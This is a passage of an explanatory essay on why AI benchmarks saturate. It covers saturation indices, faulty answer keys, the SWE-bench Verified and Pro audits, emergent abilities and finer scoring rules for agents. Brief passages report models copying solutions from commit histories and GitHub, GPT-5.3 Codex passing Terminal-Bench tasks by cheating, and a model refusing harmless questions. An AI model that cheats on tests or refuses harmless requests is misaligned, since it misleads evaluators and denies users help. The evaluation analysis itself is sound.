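The rows keep their order, but their labels change. Akhtar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied their settings. When they used all the items, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed largely intact (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 benchmarks (18.3 percent) kept their label. When they ignored test size, the correlation was 0.88 and 23.3 percent kept their label. When they compared the best score with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, the correlation was 0.92 and 48.3 percent kept their label.

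They correctly conclude that the ordering is stable, but their best-known result, that nearly half of the benchmarks are highly saturated, is a count of labels. For a given pair of scores, a larger effective number of items can only lower the index, so the 49 benchmarks that changed label when the full sample was used must all have moved toward "less saturated". The index is a reasonable way to decide which of two benchmarks needs attention first, but a poor basis for a rule such as "retire anything above 0.7".

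Neither value of m is obviously right. Counting 1,000 items as 32 would make sense if many of them were near-copies, or if prompts and graders added a lot of noise, but a fixed square root doesn't measure either. The full-sample version treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Suppose the 95 percent model solved every item that the 93 percent model solved, plus 20 more. Two equally good models would split 20 disagreements this unevenly only about once in 500,000 tries, so the gap would be real beyond reasonable doubt, even though R is only 1.88. Leaderboards publish only totals, so the index can't use item-by-item results, though a developer who has them can.

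"Low" is also an odd label for the example's index of 0.03. The paper treats two models as distinguishable at 95 percent confidence only if R exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to an index below about 0.02. Most of the "low" band is above that value, where a benchmark's first and fifth models are not distinguishable by the paper's own test.

A more serious problem is that the index doesn't measure how much room is left, which is half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by construction. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top models score about 79 percent. The researchers acknowledge that this is probably stagnation, but the benchmark still counts as very highly saturated.

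### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues took most of their 60 benchmarks from 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. All 60 are text-only and have usable leaderboards. The index was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 for which it was very high.

They then tested several popular explanations of why benchmarks saturate. Age and test size had the most consistent effects in a statistical model that considered the explanations together. Among benchmarks under two years old, 42.9 percent were highly saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests had lower index values, but this is partly because the index's formula includes the number of items.

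Several supposed safeguards made no reliable difference:

- Benchmarks with private test sets had about the same index values as public ones.
- Open-ended answers did no better than multiple choice (31 benchmarks against 28).
- The 46 benchmarks with freely written items did not differ significantly from the 14 built from templates.
- Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

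The finding about private test sets deserves the least weight, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about 48 percent of benchmarks are saturated, there is a 7 percent chance that none of four would be. Even that result would have been weak evidence that keeping a test set private helps, and the actual mix of saturated and unsaturated private benchmarks is weak evidence that it doesn't. Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but it would have been more accurate to call the result inconclusive.

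A benchmark's popularity did not affect saturation once its age was taken into account. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, remained unsaturated after years of use.

Their advice to benchmark owners is to publish the uncertainty and the spread of the top scores, use larger tests or harder items, refresh the questions, and decide in advance when to revise or retire the benchmark. The first takes almost no effort, yet few people do it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Akhtar and Reuel add in their slides that regulators who write fixed lists of benchmarks into their procedures often can't update the lists as fast as the benchmarks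 become outdated.

### Wrong answer keys as a false ceiling

The highest score a model can reach by answering correctly is often below 100 percent, because some items have a wrong official answer or a faulty automatic test. If a share e of the items are faulty, a model that solves every item correctly scores only 1 − e. With 6 percent faulty items, the ceiling is 94 percent.

A false ceiling also hides differences just below it. If one model would solve 96 percent of correctly marked items and another 99 percent, the weaker one makes four times as many mistakes. On the test with 6 percent faulty items, they score 90.2 and 93.1 percent, and the weaker model appears to make only 1.4 times as many mistakes, because the faulty items cause most of the recorded failures.

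A score above the false ceiling needs an explanation. If the key has wrong answers for 60 of 1,000 items, a model that scores 970 must have matched the key's wrong answer on at least 30 of them. The most likely explanation is that the model saw the key, usually in its training data. But it may also share a common misconception with the person who wrote the key, or have guessed well on questions with two defensible answers, or the auditors may have counted sound items as faulty.

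The older benchmarks MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects) and GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems) made this problem familiar. Researchers rechecked the questions in both, found wrong and ambiguous ones, and published corrected versions. Akhtar and colleagues' 60 benchmarks include both the original MMLU and a corrected version, MMLU-Redux. Some bad items are hard to classify. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the author describes a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong in May 2026. He thinks it is an accidental trick question, and people get it wrong too.

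Auditors now use AI agents to look for faults on a much larger scale. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 168 benchmarks. The agents reported major flaws in 5 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and in 137 of the 500 they checked from Humanity's Last Exam. If each flaw made the official answer unreachable, the highest score a model could honestly earn would be about 97 percent on GPQA Diamond and 73 percent on the checked questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agents found no major flaws in 114 tasks from the telecom test on which Opus 4.6 scored 99.3 percent. That result supports taking the score at face value.

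These counts are rough because a major flaw can make an item easier instead of impossible, and agents can flag a bad item for the wrong reason. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes an earlier study that checked such auditors' flags against defects that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. In that study, counting every flag on a defective task as a detection overstated the share of defects found by up to 54 percentage points.

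Even as rough figures, they show that a benchmark can have a low saturation index and still mark answers wrongly. Humanity's Last Exam has a low index because its top models' scores are far apart, yet more than a quarter of the audited questions may be faulty.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model receives a real software project and a description of a problem that human programmers once fixed, then writes its own fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed those with serious flaws.

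Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. By the definition above, this could have been stagnation or saturation under a false ceiling. To find out, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in at least 59.4 percent of these tasks.

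In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the task description. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. In one such task, the human programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three although the description included only one.

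The flawed share comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best score at the time. Most of the gap between that best score and 100 percent would have been impossible to close honestly.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and found that each could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions from memory. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced its description and exact line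 numbers.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It argued that further gains would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

Six weeks later, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9 percent. That is about 470 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 or so that OpenAI had found flawed. Anthropic argued that memorization did not explain the improvement. It had a Claude model estimate how likely each fix was to have come from memory, based on signs such as copied code and distinctive comments. This kind of check is good at catching copied text, but it could easily miss a model that remembers only the name `edit_only` and writes the rest itself. A stronger model may also often be able to infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code,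 in which case many of the tasks were very hard but not impossible, and the true limit was above 83.6 percent. We can't tell from the published scores how much each explanation contributed.

### Retiring a benchmark or repairing it

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks come from the history of real projects in much the same way. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check had flagged 27.4 percent of the tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers had put the figure at 34.1 percent.

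Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, which raises scores instead of capping them. If tasks with this as their main fault are excluded, roughly 23 to 25 percent of the benchmark's tasks still count as broken, and the highest score a model could reach without cheating or memorization would be about 76 percent. The best model had scored higher, and memorized training data was not the only possible explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

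Replacing one flawed benchmark with another had taken five months and solved little. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark instead. Some of them work at Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark and has an interest in keeping it in use, but they describe the repairs in detail. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89. Most of the rewritten instructions only spelled out a requirement that was already in the tests. When engineers corrected a task that an audit had flagged, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the new version before it was included. The team also cut off internet access during the test. One frontier model had passed 351 tasks by copying solutions from GitHub, and it passed only 237 of them when GitHub was blocked.

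The benchmark itself had been limiting scores. One task asked for a list of installed Mac applications, and its tests expected names without the ".app" ending, which the instructions had not mentioned. No system had solved this task, but all five systems tested did once the instructions mentioned the ending. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 percent on the 642 remaining tasks, failing four.

The repair therefore replaced a false ceiling with a true one. The top five scores on the new version range from 99.4 down to 95.6 percent, which gives a saturation index of 0.47, or "moderate". LiveBench, with 21 points of room left, has an index of 0.99. The index depends on how closely the top five models score today and doesn't account for the fact that no future model can beat Opus 5 by more than 0.6 points on the repaired benchmark. A benchmark's owner needs to consider both the index and the remaining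 room when deciding whether to retire it.

Dan and colleagues argue that the repaired benchmark is still worth running. Most systems in use are not the best ones, and the cheaper and open models they tested scored between 87.2 and 97.5 percent. When nearly every task is solvable, testers can also compare how many tokens (pieces of text) systems use per solved task. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million with one set of tools and 2.6 million with another, at almost the same accuracy. And if a new version of a product fails a task that every recent system solves, its developer has probably broken something. These uses all depend on a correct answer key, but they don't require the benchmark to distinguish the top models.

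*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) treats benchmark maintenance as routine. It describes agents that gather evidence about each task, check that a known correct solution reliably passes within its time and memory limits, and propose repairs to the benchmark's owners. The accepted repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, became version 2.1.

When scores reach a benchmark's true ceiling, repairs can't make it measure further progress, and the case for replacing it is strong. Epoch AI considers GPQA clearly saturated and expects its successors to require more time and money, since they will have to give up at least one convenience, such as short tasks or easy grading. Scores on a new test also can't be compared directly with earlier results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a statistical method that places different benchmarks on one scale.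 Researchers can use it to follow progress across several generations of tests, provided that enough models have been tested on more than one of them.

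## The view that the scoring rule is at fault

New benchmarks are expensive, and some researchers think that when scores are near zero or 100 percent, changing the scoring rule is often enough. On this view, the models' answers still differ, but the rule discards the difference. A teacher who marks long division by the final answer alone gives the same zero to a pupil who got the last digit wrong and to one who left the page blank. She could tell them apart with the same exam by giving credit for the working.

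### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing marking

For floor effects, this view grew out of a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of cases. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted these jumps. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

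Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the flat stretches were floor effects. Many of the tests gave credit only if the whole answer was right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that all L tokens of an answer are right is

pᴸ.

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives the following results.

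| Accuracy per token | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 10 |
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

If per-token accuracy rises from 50 to 80 percent across a series of models, they will seem to have learned almost nothing, because even the last one gets only about 1 percent of answers right. A smaller rise in per-token accuracy, from 80 to 95 percent, then lifts the score from 1 to 36 percent. A tester who counted wrong tokens would have seen steady progress throughout. Real errors aren't independent, so the formula is only approximate, but its curves look much like the published ones.

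Marking multiple-choice answers as right or wrong can have a similar effect. A model gets the point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. Suppose that probability rises from 5 to 34 percent while a wrong option stays at 35. The score remains zero, but a further rise to 36 percent earns full marks.

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted how many tokens needed correcting, instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden jump in performance became a smooth rise. They then went back to the strict rule with more test questions, and even the smallest models scored above chance. The second result is harder to dispute because what the test measured had not changed.

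They also re-examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed cases. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in it appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and right-or-wrong multiple choice. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those rules. Their re-scoring of Google's LaMDA models is better evidence. The jumps disappeared when they replaced right-or-wrong marks with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability a model gives to the correct option.

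Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability, was already falling while the scores were flat. But they considered a lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where no answer is partly correct. They added that they couldn't predict from the smoothly falling loss when the score would start to rise.

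### Sampling until the model passes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, objected to changing the metric for a different reason. They argued that people care about whether the code runs or the answer is right, and that a smooth substitute is a poor measure of that. They therefore kept the strict rule and measured very low success rates more precisely.

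Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same question until it has passed r times, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With r = 1, a model that first passes on attempt 40,000 gets an estimate of 1 in 40,000, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly record zero. To limit computation, the researchers stopped at about 100,000 attempts.

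They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Success rates were around 1 in 100,000 for the small models and rose steadily with size. From the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that the largest would solve 5.987 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and it solved 5.990 percent. That was the best of four predictions made with this version of the method. The other three missed by about 2, 3 and 19 percent of the true value. The result is still impressive because two of the four true scores were below half a percent and would barely have shown on an ordinary test.

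PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the small improvements. It also didn't make every jump predictable. On five of eight tests that asked models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, progress sped up as the models grew, so a forecast based on the small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models had a measured success rate of zero even after 100,000 attempts.

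The speed-up conflicts with a common explanation of emergence, that hard tasks take many steps and a model must get all of them right. Hu and colleagues proved that if the success rate on each step follows the usual scaling law, progress on the whole task should slow down relative to that law, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves faster with model size eventually takes over. This fits their curves, but they didn't examine the models' internals to check it.

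### Jumps that survive a finer score

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models called Pythia at five sizes, with ten training runs per size. They tracked the probability each model gave the correct next token, for example when it had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The jump came at a different time in each run, and in some runs of the smaller models it never came.

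They traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability.

Probability can also show a floor effect, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is too small to see on a linear scale. But the researchers also trained models on artificial puzzles and tracked the loss, which is logarithmic and would have shown such a rise. The loss also fell in sudden steps, and they matched one of these to the moment when two attention heads learned a particular part of the puzzle.

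This is good evidence that learning can be abrupt, but the models were tiny by current standards and the jumps came during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. Jumps during training are still related to model size, because larger models learned the patterns earlier and in more of the runs. If performance in each run jumps at a random time, the average over many runs can still rise gradually with size. Some abilities may also require a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve without a certain number of layers.

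The dispute was not fully settled by late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores and in the models' internals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Whichever side is right, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has sensible advice for anyone who sees a row of zeros, which is to try a continuous score, vary the prompts, and look for internal measures that change before the visible score does.

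A jump can matter even when all-or-nothing marking fully explains it. A bank can't use a 20-digit account number with one wrong digit, so a model that improves from 80 to 95 percent accuracy per digit goes from useless to sometimes useful for the bank. A finer score, such as per-digit accuracy, is better for forecasting when a model will become useful, but the all-or-nothing score is better for deciding whether it already is.

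### Why pass marks stop ranking agents

At the ceiling, the argument is mostly about agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Most agent benchmarks reduce each attempt to a pass or a fail. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published results from eight benchmarks and found two faults in this practice.

One fault is that a pass or fail carries too little information to separate close competitors. The ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified's official leaderboard were within 3.6 points of one another, and no two of them differed significantly, because the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. Each agent still had solvable tasks left, since each solved roughly four-fifths of the tasks but together they solved 91 percent. The leaderboard does not include the much higher scores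 that Anthropic and others have reported for their own models.

Errors in the tests were also larger than the gaps between agents. When other researchers strengthened the tests, the median agent lost 17.7 percent of its passes. Among the top 30 agents, this correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed. Dong and colleagues then removed the same share of passes at random, which also reversed about eight pairs. The order of neighbours on the leaderboard was therefore mostly noise. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, had the same problem, since no two neighbours in the top ten differed significantly.

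The other fault of pass/fail scoring is that it discards differences between passing results. A program that just meets a speed requirement gets the same score as one that runs ten times faster. To measure how much information is lost, the researchers needed benchmarks with a published continuous result for each attempt, and they found five. ALE-Bench consists of programming contests, and MLE-bench of machine-learning competitions. In SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune, agents try to speed up software, and METR's tasks are mainly software work.

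They scored the same attempts in three ways: pass or fail against a reference such as the median human contestant, partial credit up to the reference, and credit that kept increasing beyond it. They then counted how many tiers the ten best models fell into, where a tier is a group of models whose performance can't be distinguished on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with credit up to the reference | Tiers with credit beyond it |
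|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (7 models) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

ALE-Bench is the clearest case. Five models beat the median human on 39 of its 40 problems, so a pass mark set at the median human score could not separate them, although their contest scores still differed. But ALE-Bench officially uses those contest scores, and it was saturated only under the pass mark the researchers imposed. Giving credit for results beyond the reference helped separate models a little on AlgoTune and not at all on SWE-fficiency or MLE-bench, where the pass mark still separated them. The table therefore shows that a pass mark can hide differences between models once most good models exceed it. It is weaker support for the paper's broader conclusion that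 much of the saturation in agent benchmarks comes from the scoring.

A continuous score can even separate models less well than pass/fail scoring. SWE-fficiency's official score combines speedups in a way that lets failed tasks dominate. It put all seven models in one tier, while pass/fail scoring put them in four.

### A higher bar and a longer scale

Raising a pass mark that every model exceeds can replace a ceiling effect with a floor effect. Dong and colleagues tried a higher mark on ALE-Bench, with 46 models released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. When they required models to match the contest winner instead of the median human, the ten best of the later models split into two tiers, but 89 percent of the earlier models and 73 percent of the later ones scored zero on every problem. A pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models put the ten best later models in a single tier.

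Their own proposal keeps a pass/fail check for whether the work is valid, then grades how good it is. Let J be the measured quantity, such as a speedup, J₀ the baseline and J₁ the result of a strong reference solution. The score for a valid attempt is

s = log(J/J₀)/log(J₁/J₀),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Suppose the baseline is the original program and an expert made it run four times as fast. An agent that doubles the speed gets 0.5, one that matches the expert gets 1, and one that reaches a 16-fold speedup gets 2. Anything from 64-fold upward gets 3.

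Because the score is logarithmic, each doubling of speed earns the same credit, whatever the starting speed or unit. The logarithm also keeps a few tasks from dominating the total. On ALE-Bench, where the contest scores for one problem span four orders of magnitude, the top 5 percent of tasks supplied 79 percent of a simple linear score but only 11 percent of the logarithmic one. The score is capped at 3 because dividing by a tiny reference improvement inflates it. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert had made the program only 0.1 percent faster, and without the cap that task would have accounted for a third of the total. The cap is a new ceiling, but only 4 percent of the ALE-Bench attempts reached it. With this score, no model in either group got zero on every task, and the top ten split into two tiers in the earlier group and three in the later one.

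### What the Terminal-Bench tests threw away

Some pass/fail tests already measure a quantity and then discard it. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, compares the time with a threshold and reports only whether the agent passed. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks work this way.

They re-ran 13 of these tasks three times with each of four models, changing the tests only to print the measured quantity. Pass rates couldn't separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet on a task about speeding up a financial calculation, which all three passed every time, Opus 5 typically achieved a 10.9-fold speedup, while the other two achieved 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution. On another task, recovering a trained model, the typical error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a nearly 40-fold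 difference.

These gaps on single tasks are much more convincing than any overall ranking. Across all 13 tasks, the printed quantities separated only one more pair of models (Opus 5 and Gemini) than the pass rates did, and that difference disappeared when the researchers compared only the attempts that passed. The remedy is also limited to tasks that produce a quantity. A bug fix, for example, has no natural measure of how good it is. Dong and colleagues found no tasks that produce a quantity in samples of 20 to 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench.

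### Humanity's First Exam

When answers can only be right or wrong, a tester can still make the scoring rule stricter by requiring repeated success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

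On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time, which leaves little room to compare them. The stricter score is the probability that a model gets a whole family right four times in a row, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure, the same five models ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent and averaged 85.8.

A single mistake can remove most of a family's score. Suppose 23 of a family's 24 attempts are correct, for an ordinary accuracy of 95.8 percent. For the question with the mistake, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and only five of them avoid the wrong answer, so the family's score is one-third.

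The same all-or-nothing marking that held down the small GPT-3 models' scores is applied here to models near the ceiling. If errors were independent, a model with 97.8 percent accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right 70 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had that accuracy but scored 92.4 percent, because nearly all of its mistakes were on a few questions it consistently got wrong. The rule moves the informative range upward, which makes strong models easier to compare but weak ones harder. The weakest model tested fell from 68.7 to 18.6 percent, and a much weaker one would score close to zero.

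The wider gaps under the stricter rule overstate how much a tester gains from using it. GPT-6.2 Astra led the fifth-ranked model, Gemini 4 Carbon, by 2.2 points on a single try and by 11.9 under the stricter rule, more than five times as much. But the error margins also grew, from about 1.6 points to between 4 and 6.5. If the two models' scores are independent, the gap rises from about 1.9 standard errors to 3.0. This improvement is real and comes from information that is mostly lost in the average. Astra's failures were consistent, while Carbon more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another.

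Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. The scores also don't support a comparison with people. Human volunteers got 90.8 percent of the original questions right on a single try, but nobody tested them on repeated tries or on the variants.

### When a finer score measures something else

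The main objection to all these remedies is that a new scoring rule may measure something different from the old one. Counting wrong digits in a sum, for example, treats 9,000 and 1,001 as equally close to 1,000. A model could get fewer digits wrong by learning how long answers usually are and that many end in zero, without getting better at addition.

Some of the re-scored benchmarks show this. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0 percent under the stricter rule, but would have scored 67.4 if refusals and answers cut off by a length limit had counted as correct. Part of its score thus reflects how readily it refuses harmless questions. Whether a measure of reliability should include that depends on what the tester wants to know. Dong and colleagues' attempt to combine quality and cost into one number on ALE-Bench failed more clearly. Among the later models, the combined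 score had a correlation of −0.35 with contest ratings, so it mostly ranked the models by how cheap they were. They recommend reporting cost separately.

A continuous score can also fail to separate models. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) used graded scores to rank models on five text-generation tasks. For summaries of government reports, they had to drop a measure of similarity in meaning because all the models scored within 0.02 of one another.

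Before re-scored answers are used to revise an old verdict, there should be evidence that the new score tracks the original target. The easiest check is whether the two scores rank models in the same order in the middle of the scale, where both work. An outside standard also helps. Among the later ALE-Bench models, Dong and colleagues' graded score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with contest ratings, compared with 0.91 for the pass mark. The improvement may be due to chance, but the graded score still tracked the target. Its rankings were also slightly more consistent between random halves of the tasks, though consistency alone is weak evidence that a score measures the right thing.

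Prediction is a harder test of a finer score. If the score detects an ability at an early stage, its values for weak models should predict how stronger models perform under the original scoring rule, as Hu and colleagues' estimates did for HumanEval. For Humanity's First Exam, the equivalent test would be whether models with higher consistency scores fail less often in long, real tasks than their single-try accuracy would suggest. Kelly and colleagues tested only single questions and leave such tasks to future work.

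A developer can also train a model to raise the finer score and check whether the original score rises too. If only the finer score improves, the model has probably learned to exploit the finer score's rule. It also helps to read the unusual answers. In the Terminal-Bench re-run, GPT-5.3 Codex passed twice by cheating. The pass/fail test accepted both attempts, but they stood out in the printed quantities.

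## The view that the tasks are at the wrong difficulty

A finer scoring rule helps little when a model solves every item easily or makes no progress on any. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, would say the items are at the wrong difficulty. In their view, no test is informative for every test-taker, so testers should choose items to match each test-taker's ability, as an optician moves on to smaller letters once the patient can read the large ones. A benchmark that has reached its ceiling for the best models may still be a good test of weaker ones, and one on which every current model scores zero may become useful for later models.

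### What a single item is worth

Item response theory puts test-takers and items on a common scale. In its two-parameter version, a test-taker of ability θ passes an item with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model passes it half the time. Its discrimination, a, sets how quickly the chance of passing rises around that point. A model one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 73 percent of the time if a is 1, and 88 percent of the time if a is 2. Statisticians estimate these numbers by recording many models' right and wrong answers to many items, then finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those answers most likely.

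An item's information measures how much it helps to pin down θ. In this model it is

a²P(1 − P).

The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. For a fixed value of *a*, an item gives the most information when the model has an even chance of passing it.

| Chance of passing | P(1 − P) | Items needed to match one passed half the time |
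|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 |

An item that a model passes 99 percent of the time carries about one twenty-fifth as much information as an item it passes half the time, and so does an item it fails 99 percent of the time. This information depends on P(1 − P), where P is the probability of passing. The same term makes the error bar on a rate small near the ends of the scale, so the scores that look most precise come from the least informative items.

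Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its peak information but narrows the range over which it is useful. Two units from the item's difficulty, a discrimination of 2 gives less information (0.07) than a discrimination of 1 (0.10).

### An adaptive test, item by item

An adaptive test uses each answer to choose the next item. Suppose a tester has a pool of items at every quarter-unit of difficulty from −3 to 3, all with a discrimination of 2. All she knows about a new model is that models' abilities average 0 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 1. Her software starts with the item at 0. After each answer, it calculates the model's most probable ability and picks the unused item whose difficulty is closest to that value.

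| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate of ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.0 | wrong | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.75 | right | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1.25 | wrong | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Two right answers raise the estimate to 0.90, so the third item is harder, at 1.0. The model gets it wrong, the estimate drops to 0.64, and the software selects an item at 0.75. By the fifth item, the software has used the items closest in difficulty to the estimate, so it selects one at 1.25.

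Five answers have cut the standard error from 1 to 0.44. Five items that the model passes 99 percent of the time would have cut it only to 0.91. The tester can stop after a fixed number of items or continue until the error is small enough for her purpose.

### Adaptive tests of language models

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried this on models in training. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, from the published answers of 102 models. They then tested six other models, using 61 to 94 saved checkpoints of each. Training is a demanding case because a model starts out answering little better than chance and then improves, so no fixed set of items suits it throughout.

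The researchers compared the adaptive test with a baseline that measured accuracy on randomly drawn items. One criterion was how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measures the same ability. With 10 items, the prediction was off by an average of 10.1 ranks for the adaptive test and 20.0 for the random one. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so most of the advantage had gone. The adaptive scores were also much steadier from one checkpoint to the next, and even with 500 items they fluctuated less than half as much as the random test's scores. On MMLU, the adaptive test did better on both measures with a fiftieth of the items.

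Part of the improvement comes from the scoring method. When the researchers drew items at random but scored them with item response theory, they still got more than half of the gain in prediction. But with 500 items, these scores fluctuated slightly more than plain accuracy did, so the reduction in fluctuation came from matching items to the model.

On HellaSwag, one model's accuracy on 500 randomly chosen items stopped rising in the last 30 percent of training, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept climbing. Accuracy can hit a ceiling in this way because it gives every item the same weight, so progress on a few hard items can have little effect on the score when the model already solves many others.

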